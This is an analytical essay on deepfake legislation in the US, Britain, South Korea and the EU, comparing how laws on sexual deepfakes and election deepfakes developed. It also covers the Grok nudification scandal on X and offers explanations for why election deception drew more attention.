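Fears about AI's effect on the 2024 election led to a burst of legislation. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), from a think tank that favours limited government, counts 16 states that approved election-deepfake laws in 2024. Public Citizen lists 23 bills enacted in 18 states, including new laws in California and Minnesota, which already had some. MultiState counts 29 laws on sexual deepfakes in 22 states. Public Citizen and MultiState may define a deepfake law differently, so the difference between 23 and 29 means little, but legislatures clearly took up both subjects in 2024.

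Proposed bills fit the same pattern. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, analysed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and found that most were about political or sexual content, with a surge in 2024. Bills are a looser measure of priorities than laws, because a single legislator can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing.

The gap between the number of laws on sexual deepfakes and the number on political ones opened in 2025. According to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), states adopted 64 deepfake laws by July 10 of that year, including 42 on sexual deepfakes and 8 on political communications. In about six months, the number of states with a law on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45.

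| Date | States with laws on sexual deepfakes | States with laws on political deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| End of 2023 | At least 9 | 5 |
| January 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
| July 2026 | 48 | 33 |

The first two rows come from MultiState and Public Citizen and the others from Ballotpedia, so the jump between 2023 and 2025 may partly reflect different definitions. The last row is from *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026). In the year to July 2026, five more states passed laws on political deepfakes and only three more passed laws on sexual ones. Only five states still had no law on sexual deepfakes when that year began, so the lower number doesn't mean that legislators had lost interest in the abuse.

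Legislators remained interested in political deepfakes after 2024. R Street reports that lawmakers in 25 states were considering new election bills in early 2025, despite little evidence that AI had affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared. Many of those bills failed, and few of the laws passed in 2025 were about political deepfakes.

Both kinds of law are recent. Ryan reports that 87% of all state deepfake laws date from 2024 or later. Of the 174 laws Ballotpedia had counted by July 2025, 83 had both Democratic and Republican sponsors.

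### What the totals leave out

Of the 48 states with laws on sexual deepfakes, 36 cover both child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults, and the other 12 cover only one of these. The number of states that protect adults is therefore between 36 and 48, which is more than the 33 that have passed laws on political deepfakes.

Children had some legal protection long before deepfakes. According to Ballotpedia's mid-year report, Congress banned computer-generated child pornography in 1996, the Supreme Court found parts of that law too broad in 2002, and Congress passed a new version in 2003. The 2003 law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child in a sexual act. States have had similar laws since the 1990s, but Ballotpedia counts only bills introduced since 2019, so a state that passed no new law might already have had one that covered AI-made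 images of children.

Many of the laws protecting adults also build on older ones. By 2023, 48 states had some law against image-based sexual abuse, according to research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite. Adding the words "digitally altered" to such a law takes less work than writing a new restriction on campaign advertising and is less likely to cause a constitutional dispute. The totals of 42 and 8 are good evidence of what passed in early 2025, but they exaggerate the difference in legislative effort.

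Fichtner and Strader (2026), in *Criminalizing Deepfakes*, counted only criminal laws and found 89 enacted in 41 states between January 2018 and May 2025. They sorted the prohibited conduct into child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes made without consent, election deepfakes, and other uses such as fraud. Ballotpedia's total of 174 is almost twice as high, mainly because it includes laws that carry no criminal penalty. California's 2019 law on sexual deepfakes, for example, let victims sue but did not create a crime. Fichtner and Strader also found that definitions varied widely, so the same picture could be a crime in one state and legal in another.

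Some laws counted in the totals were unlikely to have any effect. Massachusetts enacted its election-deepfake law on November 20, 2024, two weeks after the presidential election, and the law expired in February 2025.

### Election laws in court

Most state laws on election deepfakes allow them if they carry a disclaimer, and many apply only during the 90 days before a vote. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive ones even with a disclaimer, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Penalties vary, and Montana can fine first-time violators up to $500 and imprison repeat violators for two years.

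Courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in California and Hawaii. Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire, sued on the day in September 2024 when California's governor signed two such bills. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and X later brought their own challenges. One of the laws, AB 2839, banned knowingly distributing certain deceptive election material with malice. Judge John Mendez accepted that deepfakes posed significant risks, but wrote that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" because it also hindered humour and political debate. He first suspended most of the law, then blocked it permanently in August 2025.

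The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. Mendez barred California from enforcing it against X and Rumble, this time because of Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. He did not decide whether AB 2655 violated free speech. California appealed in September 2025. Public Citizen lists Hawaii's 2024 law as struck down.

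R Street also argues that if voters learn to expect a label on every fake, they may trust the fakes that don't have one. This worry is reasonable for fakes made by people who ignore the law, such as foreign propagandists, but it applies less to an advertisement from a campaign that has to give its name.

Judges tend to scrutinise election laws closely because the US Constitution gives political speech strong protection. Laws on sexual images are easier to defend, since several state supreme courts have upheld bans on sharing real intimate pictures. But bans on the tools can still face legal challenges. In July 2026, xAI sued to block Minnesota's law against nudification technology. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law for Techdirt, thinks that people who use nudification apps deserve to be shunned but that the Minnesota law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

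### The cases that moved Congress

School cases and a celebrity case preceded the main federal bills. In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys had made fake nudes of them. One of the girls and her mother began to campaign for new laws. That month in Aledo, Texas, a classmate of 14-year-old Elliston Berry made and shared fake nudes of her. Her family tried for months to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, but the company did so only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted it. In June 2024, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act, which would make platforms remove such images quickly.

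In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 45 million views before X suspended the account, and X then temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. Within a week, senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

The timing is good evidence that the Swift images hurried Congress along, but legislative work had begun earlier. At least nine states had already acted, and Congress had considered a federal law on intimate images in 2023 without passing it. The school cases probably did more to shape what Congress passed. Swift had lawyers and millions of fans to help her get X's attention, but Berry's family could not get the pictures taken down, which is the problem the Take It Down Act tries to solve.

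### The Take It Down Act

President Donald Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025, after only two House members voted against it. The first of its two main parts makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. This part took effect immediately.

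The second part took effect a year later, in May 2026. Platforms that host users' content must give people a way to report such images, remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can take action against platforms that don't comply.

The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that May. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to complain to the agency if a platform had not acted after 48 hours. The agency is evidently preparing to enforce the rule, but neither step shows how many images platforms have removed or how often they miss the deadline.

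Free-speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected mainly to the Take It Down Act's removal rule. The Act can penalize a platform for leaving up an illegal image but not for removing a legal one by mistake, so a small company with 48 hours to decide might remove everything anyone reports. US copyright law has a similar removal process, but unlike the Act, it lets the person who posted the material contest the claim and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Critics also feared that officials would enforce the Act selectively. Trump encouraged that fear when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself.

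Some of the criticism came from people who work with victims. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the campaign group that Danielle Citron helps to lead, had wanted a federal criminal law for years and welcomed the Act's criminal provisions. But it opposed the removal rule as too easy to misuse, and warned that the rule might give victims false hope.

These objections are serious, but so is the problem the rule addresses. In the 2024 audit of X, researchers' reports of abuse led to no removals in three weeks. Voluntary policies were not working, and a victim can't wait for a court order while a picture spreads through her school. Congress could answer part of the criticism by letting people contest removals afterwards and penalising false reports. The picture would stay offline during the dispute, so victims would lose little.

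### The DEFIANCE Act and other federal bills

The DEFIANCE Act has passed the Senate twice, in July 2024 and January 2026, but has never had a vote in the House. Under the current version, as described in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake of them without consent, or who asked for one and received it. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence, although labels are enough to satisfy most state election laws. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Victims would have ten years to sue from when they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever was later.

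A right to sue would give victims some control, because they would not have to wait for a prosecutor. But it would help only those who could find out who made the picture and afford a lawyer. Even a victim who won $150,000 from a 15-year-old classmate might not be able to collect it.

Some groups that defend free speech online support the bill. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* argues that the bill is specific enough not to lead to censorship, and links to an endorsement by the Center for Democracy & Technology. The Center's support suggests that it objected to the Take It Down Act's removal rule, not to legal protection for victims.

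In July 2026, Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) repeated another outlet's report that House Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of its main supporters, a success before a possible presidential campaign. This account is second-hand and based on anonymous sources, so it is weak evidence of motive. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that the bill was still stalled on November 17. Hilton said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online. If the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

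Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that a broader bill under consideration would require platforms to remove AI-made images of people who have not licensed them, whether or not the images are sexual.

Congress has not passed a comparable law on election deepfakes. A 2025 budget bill would have overridden the state laws with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI models, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The ban could also have affected laws on sexual deepfakes. A proposed exception would have protected general laws on child sexual abuse material and on the use of a person's likeness, but its sponsors withdrew it.

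### Britain and South Korea

Britain also legislated on sexual deepfakes before it had any specific law on election deepfakes. From January 31, 2024, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime in England and Wales to share an intimate image, real or fake, without consent. By the general election that July, Parliament had passed no law specifically against political deepfakes. In 2025, Parliament also made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government did not bring that offence into force until February 2026, after the scandal over users undressing people in photos with Grok.

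The Online Safety Act also requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will see illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation of X over Grok in January 2026. If X has broken the law, Ofcom can fine it £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

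That September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. In October it published an update on its Grok investigation, which had begun nine months earlier. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X was responding faster to reports of hate and terrorist material, though Ofcom still had serious concerns. Regular monitoring may have helped with that material, but the improvement is not evidence that X handles reports of intimate images any better.

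South Korea first made it a crime to produce or distribute sexual deepfakes in 2020. In December 2023, it banned deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, in time for the parliamentary election of April 2024. That August, the discovery of sexual deepfakes at hundreds of schools caused a national scandal and led to another law within weeks. The 2020 law had made it a crime to create the images only if the maker intended to distribute them, so a suspect could claim to have made one for private use. The new law removed that defence and made it a crime to possess or watch such material, with a maximum of three years in prison.

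### The European Union's late ban

The EU's original AI Act, passed in 2024, is a better example of elections coming first. It listed AI systems intended to influence elections or voting among its "high-risk" uses, which carry extra duties. It banned several other practices but did not mention nudification. It required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that AI made them, which does little to protect someone shown in a fake nude. A separate EU directive on violence against women, also from 2024, requires member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes, but gives them until June 2027.

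The European Union added a ban on AI nudification tools to its AI Act in response to Grok. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act contained no such ban. EU governments and the European Parliament added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that people involved called it the "Grok amendment". The ban became law that July as part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on December 2.

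The same regulation postponed the rules for most high-risk systems, including those used to influence elections, to December 2027. The ban on nudification, which nobody had proposed at first, therefore took effect a year before the election rules, which had been in the Act from the start.

The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rule if it supplies a system whose purpose is to make such material, or one whose design makes such material reasonably foreseeable, without adding adequate safeguards in the second case. The second test matters for general products like Grok, whose developers can say that undressing people was never the purpose. The maximum fine is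 €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

However, the wording may exclude much of what happened on X. Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis or underwear, and such pictures arguably show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. The US Take It Down Act has the same limitation because it covers only nudity and sexual acts.

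Enforcement is another weak point. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper system for enforcing the ban. Belgium's parliament had not yet approved the law that would appoint its regulator. These delays should matter less for Grok, because the regulation gives the EU's AI Office exclusive power over AI systems built into very large platforms. National regulators matter more for small nudification sites, so those sites may benefit from the delay.

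The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and the Commission is using it to investigate X over Grok. Vergnolle, who studies the Act, argues that its rules should have helped prevent the scandal, and questions whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce existing ones. That seems a fair criticism of X's regulators, but the new ban also applies to small nudification sites, which the rules for very large platforms do not cover.

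### Have the laws reduced the abuse?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have produced the best evidence so far on whether US law has reduced the abuse. They found no fall in activity on three websites after the House vote. For each site, they compared the deepfake section over the 23 weeks after the vote with a mix of the site's other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend before it.

On the site labelled Website A, users posted an average of 737 more items a week than the estimate, and there were 111 more new or returning contributors. The section of 4chan where users request sexual material had about 3,300 extra posts a week. On Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose by about 103 a week, but there was no significant change in those tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities".

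To check whether such differences could be due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted it. On Website A, none of the 26 other sections diverged from its estimate as sharply as the deepfake section did. On 4chan there were only nine other sections, so the requests section would have ranked first about one time in ten even if the vote had no effect, and the result there is suggestive at best.

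There are other reasons to doubt that the vote caused the increases. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, around the time of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act and more than a month before the vote. 4chan had been offline from April 14 to 25 and was still recovering when the House voted. Some images tagged "AI-generated" on Website B may show people who don't exist. Mr. Deepfakes closed a week after the vote, which sent its users looking for another site. The data are much better evidence that the abuse did not fall than that the Take It Down Act made it worse.

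The study is also a limited test of the law because its data end eight months before platforms had to remove anything. It measured how users reacted to the prospect of prosecution, and many of them probably thought prosecution unlikely. Most of the requests on 4chan were anonymous. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 randomly selected posts that started threads there, and 86% asked for a sexual deepfake. The targets were mostly private people, such as the users' girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

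An earlier attempt to suppress online sexual services had similar results. In 2018 Congress passed two laws against websites that facilitated sex trafficking, and two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks. Research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite found that advertising rose again within months and that more visitors went to sites outside US jurisdiction. Mr. Deepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum, also in 2018.

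Companies that want to stay in business seem to respond to legislation more than anonymous users do. CivitAI, a site for sharing image models that people had long used to make sexual deepfakes, tightened its rules in anticipation of the Take It Down Act. Mr. Deepfakes had to close when a supplier stopped working with it, though nobody has confirmed that the Act was the reason.

Masnick reports that police have also arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Victims are suing xAI, and xAI has sued one of its own users. These cases show that investigators can identify offenders when a company keeps records and passes them on, which operators of nudification sites don't want to do.

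The abuse on X fell considerably in January 2026, when the company restricted Grok in two steps. In the days between them, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok and Ofcom opened its investigation. Official pressure probably contributed to the second restriction, although X was also facing intense public criticism. No regulator had fined X over the images by then, so the threat of a penalty may have been enough.

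## Why did attention and harm come apart?

The mismatch between attention and harm varied by institution and was clearest in early detection funding, technical research and companies' safety frameworks, which covered deception better than sexual abuse. But state legislatures passed more laws on sexual deepfakes than on political ones. An explanation that works for DARPA may therefore not apply to the Virginia legislature, and any explanation that implies neglect everywhere must be wrong or incomplete.

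### Six reasons for alarm about elections

Simon and Altay give six reasons why public discussion exaggerated the threat of AI to elections:

- Companies, academics and other experts can gain from overstating what AI can do.
- Experts in different fields disagree, and the public hears most from computer scientists, who don't specialise in how people vote.
- Bold claims attract more attention than careful ones, which leads to more coverage and funding.
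- Politicians don't want to look passive, and a new technology can be easier to discuss than inequality or social reform.
- Many people think they must act before a technology becomes entrenched and hard to change.
- Journalists, officials and activists, especially in unstable democracies, have seen people use digital tools for surveillance and hate campaigns, and are sincerely worried.

They add that people often overestimate technology's power to change society. People also tend to think others are easier to fool than themselves, which researchers call the third-person effect. A voter can be confident of spotting a fake recording and still fear that it will change the election result.

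Most of the six reasons apply equally to sexual deepfakes, so they don't explain why elections got more attention. A fake nude of a pop star draws public attention, and a politician can look decisive by banning nudification apps. DeepNude was also a good reason to act early.

Commercial interest might explain some of the difference. A company that warns its model could persuade voters also makes the model sound powerful, but it gains nothing by announcing that its image generator can undress women. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework covered persuasion but not sexual images. However, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, which is hard to explain if the purpose was advertising. Simon and Altay infer motives from what people stood to gain, which is weak evidence of what any particular company intended.

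The dominance of computer scientists is a better explanation. Software can estimate whether a picture is authentic but not whether the person in it consented, so if computer scientists had the most influence, we would expect many studies of authenticity and few of consent. In the early research that Godulla and colleagues reviewed, computer scientists mostly worked on detection, while lawyers wrote most of the papers on pornography.

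The alarm still seems to have been sincere. In a large survey of AI researchers that Simon and Altay cite, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information, and 79% about the manipulation of public opinion.

### Deepfakes as a security problem

After Russia interfered in the 2016 US election, many officials came to see disinformation as a national security issue. Deepfakes appeared a year later, and people who worked to counter foreign propaganda may have treated them as another form of it. If so, security bodies would probably mention private victims mainly when their humiliation could affect the state.

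The Congressional Research Service's briefings fit this closely, since they discuss the blackmail of officials and people with access to secrets but don't mention sexual images. The 2019 House hearing also fits, since Adam Schiff opened it by talking about Russia's hacking.

The dates of DARPA's spending don't fit as well. MediFor's first $17 million was for a fiscal year that ended in September 2016, before the election, so the programme can't have begun as a reaction to the result. The interference may have contributed to the much larger request of May 2017. But DARPA already wanted to check images for military and intelligence analysts, and probably would have continued to without any scandal over the election.

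A security framing also can't explain the choices of people who weren't working on security. Participants in University College London's 2020 exercise were ranking crimes, yet they put AI-assisted stalking in the group of least concern.

### Who was in the room

Every elected politician has a personal reason to worry about election deepfakes. Far fewer have been targets of sexual deepfakes, and nearly all the known targets in Congress were women. Most members of Congress may therefore have found it easier to imagine themselves in a fake bribery video than in a fake nude.

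Personal exposure did not decide legislators' priorities. Election deepfakes threatened them directly, yet by the end of 2023 more states had laws on sexual deepfakes than on political ones. Concern about sexual abuse was also not limited to its likely victims, since the two members who raised it in the 2019 hearing, Mike Quigley and Denny Heck, were both men.

Legislators can learn about a harm from other people. Danielle Citron described Rana Ayyub's case to the House committee, and Elliston Berry's family told Senator Ted Cruz's office about the pictures on Snapchat. The explanation may work better for expert groups, which ordinary people can't contact as they would a legislator's office. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop for specialists in AI and security. Citron, by contrast, had spent years working on intimate-image abuse when she co-wrote *Deep Fakes*,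 which puts harm to individuals first.

Those are only two documents, and their authors differed in many ways besides experience with victims. Inviting specialists also might not have moved deepfakes up the list, since the online abuse experts whom UN Women consulted did not put AI at the top of theirs.

### People harmed by products they never used

Whether AI companies protect third parties seems to depend on whether those people can make trouble for them. An election candidate has staff and lawyers and might soon be writing the companies' regulations. Companies worked hard to protect candidates. Meta blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the US candidates, and 20 companies signed the Munich accord. Developers did little for the woman in a nudified photograph. The weak accountability to third parties that the Carnegie Mellon team saw in its incident data could explain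 this, but it doesn't explain why companies protected candidates, who are third parties too.

The record of removals supports this version. X acted within days for Taylor Swift, but Snapchat acted for Berry only after a senator's office contacted the company. X also responded faster to copyright claims, which can expose a platform to legal liability, than to reports of abuse. These cases are consistent with companies responding to pressure, though they don't show what the employees involved were thinking.

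Public opinion may put little pressure on companies. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios in which an imaginary AI tool went wrong. Participants widely recognised failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but often missed those that began with a developer's decisions about design or release. Many wanted users and the public, as well as governments and companies, to help deal with the risks. Someone who thinks this way might blame a boy who made a fake nude and overlook the company that released the tool without a safeguard. The study did not test whether such views affect what companies do.

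### Love Canal and the spread of alarm

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this shortcut can spread a belief through a society. People with little information adopt the belief because others seem to hold it, and some who doubt it keep quiet to avoid disapproval. The more people repeat the belief, the easier it is to recall and the more plausible it seems. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and they call people who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

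Their longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. It lay beside a disused canal that a company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, and in early 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency judged that these posed no threat. But frightening newspaper stories continued, and a resident named Lois Gibbs went door to door to organise protests. She and other campaigners later decided to take two coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news.

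That August, New York's health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril". People who questioned the danger risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein report that follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

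Fear of election deepfakes developed in a partly similar way. Simon and Altay found that the share of English-language news stories mentioning AI, elections and threats together rose after 2022, while prominent experts repeated the warnings.

However, several researchers, including Simon and Altay, published their doubts before the 2024 elections, and a strong cascade would have silenced them. Coverage has also fallen since the elections, whereas Americans still ranked hazardous waste as the country's worst environmental problem in 1987 and 1988.

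The theory does suggest why the abuse of private people was slower to become a public issue. Campaigners need examples that others can see or easily imagine. Schiff could play a cloned voice and a face-swap for his committee, but showing a sexual deepfake would have repeated the abuse. Victims also have good reasons to avoid publicity, and those who speak out have to ask the public to care about an image that people shouldn't view.

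Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that Sunstein's work on risk treats too much public concern as error. They argue that decisions about risk also express cultural values on which people disagree. Someone who puts election deception first may do so to defend democratic government, without having misjudged the number of fakes. Evidence that fakes were few would correct a mistaken estimate but would not settle a disagreement about values.

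### Oil spills, school cases and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop separately. When they come together, a policy window opens and a new law becomes possible. In 1984 he coined the term "focusing event" for something that draws attention to a problem, such as a disaster, a powerful symbol or "the personal experience of a policy maker".

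Thomas Birkland later defined the term more narrowly. His focusing events are sudden and fairly rare, harm or threaten to harm a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper Birkland co-wrote, cites the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska as an example. The spill ended a long deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

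A fake recording released two days before a vote fits Birkland's definition well, but a nudified photograph in a school group chat doesn't, because the harm is scattered across thousands of schools and officials may never hear of most cases. It is more like the disease outbreaks that DeLeo and colleagues discuss, which officials usually notice as statistics accumulate. There were hardly any statistics on sexual deepfakes. These differences would make election deception easier to put on an agenda even if nobody thought the abuse was unimportant.

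The Swift images of January 2024 were sudden and widely seen, but the House still hasn't voted on the DEFIANCE Act, which senators introduced in response. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that windows open as experience with a problem accumulates, sometimes with help from neighbouring jurisdictions. The Take It Down Act fits that pattern better. It followed cases at several schools, and more than 30 states had their own laws by the time Congress passed it.

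South Korea changed its law within weeks of its 2024 school scandal, but legislators mainly had to close a gap in an existing law.

The theory of focusing events explains laws after they pass better than it predicts them. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance which ones will have an effect. Someone looking back from a law can easily find a scandal that preceded it and overlook the scandals that no law followed.

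### Research that nobody did

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored even though campaigners or civil society groups think it could benefit the public. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) argue in *Undone Science* that elites set the agendas of public and private funders, so expensive research tends to follow the interests and assumptions of privileged groups. They stress that this is only a tendency, because funders differ and researchers have some independence.

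In one of their cases, regulators in the United States and Canada assessed chlorinated chemicals one at a time and restricted those they could prove harmful. Greenpeace and an official advisory body on the Great Lakes objected that there were far too many to assess individually, perhaps hundreds of thousands including by-products. They wanted regulators to treat the whole class as suspect and industry to develop alternatives. But companies had spent decades developing chlorine products, and the alternatives that other research might have produced did not exist.

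Deepfake research has also followed its funders' priorities. DARPA and Facebook paid for software to judge authenticity, and Raza found almost no detection papers on intimate images of private people. Detectors also assess one picture at a time, whereas a ban on nudification tools covers a whole class of products.

Another possible reason for the gap, besides money, is that legal and ethical barriers make the abuse hard to study. The US National Science Foundation supported work on nudification websites, so some public money was available for the subject.

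The definition of undone science also requires that somebody asked for the research. The clearest example may therefore be research on preventing online abuse, which the experts UN Women consulted wanted but few researchers had done. This gap has little to do with AI, and funding better detectors would not fill it.

### Having a word for the harm

In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after a professor repeatedly made unwanted sexual advances. She applied for unemployment benefits but could not explain to the official why she had left, because the term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. Wood and other women came up with the term while planning a public meeting about such experiences.

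The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2006) calls Wood's difficulty hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when a society lacks the shared concepts that a disadvantaged group needs to make sense of an important experience. Wood was wronged by the harassment and again by her inability to make others understand it.

If this had happened with sexual deepfakes, victims would have struggled to describe the harm, and institutions would have fitted it into categories meant for something else. There is good evidence that institutions did so. Mahr argues that the central harm is making and circulating the images without consent, but nearly all the papers that Liu and colleagues analysed treated deepfakes as deceptive. Revenge-porn laws that covered only the victim's own nudity are another example.

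Researchers had a concept that covered fake sexual images by 2017, when McGlynn and Rackley included photoshopped pictures in image-based sexual abuse. The word "deepfake" was not yet widely known. The 19th (2024), an American news organisation, reports that researchers, advocates and survivors have long preferred "image-based sexual abuse" to "revenge porn". "Revenge porn" suggests a vengeful former partner, so it poorly describes abuse by a stranger with a nudification app.

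Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, discusses an objection to Fricker that fits this case better. The objection is that a marginalised group may have developed good concepts that other people don't use. Citron and her colleagues could describe the harm precisely in 2019, and Congress heard the description, but many computer scientists and security officials kept asking whether a picture would fool anyone. They may have ignored the victims' account, or they may have been working on a different problem.

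### An old crime

Institutions may also have left sexual deepfakes off their AI agendas because they saw such images as an existing crime committed with a new tool. MediaWell, a research-review project of the US Social Science Research Council, describes pornographic deepfakes as the newest form of image-based sexual abuse. It also reports that Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline had 98% more cases in April 2020, during the first pandemic lockdown, than a year earlier. The helpline's staff had little reason to treat AI as a separate subject.

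If this explanation is right, work on these harms should appear under other headings, such as criminal law, child protection and violence against women, and much of it does. Virginia added deepfakes to its revenge-porn law, the Internet Watch Foundation handled AI-made images alongside photographs, and StopNCII accepts both real and fake pictures. The EU left nudification out of its 2024 AI Act but covered the sharing of sexual deepfakes in a directive on violence against women the same year. Looking only at documents about AI would therefore lead someone to underestimate what governments were doing.

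But political deception is old too. Existing rules already covered the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, yet legislatures, companies and the EU still put election deception on their AI agendas. Age alone therefore can't explain why election deception got an AI policy and sexual abuse did not. Some older systems also worked too poorly to justify leaving the abuse to them, as the unanswered reports to X show.

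### What the law allowed

In the United States, Section 230 protects websites, so states could punish a person who shared a sexual deepfake but had little power to make the site remove it. This helps explain why state laws mostly targeted individuals and the national removal rule for platforms came later, through the federal Take It Down Act.

Free-speech law probably also made legislators and civil liberties groups cautious about requiring platforms to remove content, and some campaigners for victims shared that concern. So officials' slowness to act on platforms is poor evidence that they did not care about victims.

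The same constraints were at least as strict for elections, as the rulings against the California and Hawaii laws showed. Free-speech law can therefore help explain why more laws on sexual deepfakes have passed and survived, but not why elections got more attention elsewhere. It didn't stop DARPA from funding help for victims or a company from testing its image generator. Section 230 doesn't apply in Europe, so it can't explain why the AI Act's first version mentioned elections but not nudification.

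### Harm to individuals and harm to societies

Some risk analysts deliberately put harm to whole societies first, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Working courts, police and regulators can deal with many individual harms one at a time, but a stolen election can give control of those institutions to people who would misuse them. An analyst could hold this view and still fully accept that sexual abuse is common and severe.

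This explanation is easier to check than most because the analysts often published their criteria. The World Economic Forum's definition of a global risk and Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe both require very high levels of damage. These criteria explain why such documents omit sexual images, without any need to assume that the analysts were careless or indifferent.

We would expect documents with a wider scope to include the abuse, as Biden's executive order did. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and the UCL exercise do not fit this pattern, because their stated scope included harm to individuals. Both groups may have given extra weight to harm to society without saying so, but these documents are weaker evidence of a deliberate choice than a published threshold is.

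### The turn of 2025

In the first half of 2025, states passed far more laws on sexual deepfakes than on political ones, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act. The explanations above have different implications for that period.

| Explanation | What one would expect in 2025 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy windows | New laws after repeated scandals, where a solution was ready | Good |
| Existing crime | States extend laws they already have | Good, but not for the timing |
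| Free-speech and liability law | Laws on sexual images pass more easily than election laws | Good, but not for the timing |
| Availability cascade | New laws after vivid cases and campaigns | Fair, though it could fit many other outcomes |
| Missing or ignored concept | Laws begin to treat real and fake images alike | Fair |
| Weak accountability to third parties | Companies change little until a law requires it | Fair, but not for the timing |
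| Legislators' personal exposure | Elections remain the priority | Poor |
| Security framing | Foreign deception remains the priority | Poor |
| Preference for harms to society | Elections remain the priority | Poor |

Most states had laws on intimate images well before 2025, and the constitutional protection of political speech is much older. These long-standing conditions made it easier to legislate on sexual deepfakes, but they can't by themselves explain why so many legislators chose to do so at about the same time. The school cases, the Swift images and the victims' campaigns explain the timing better.

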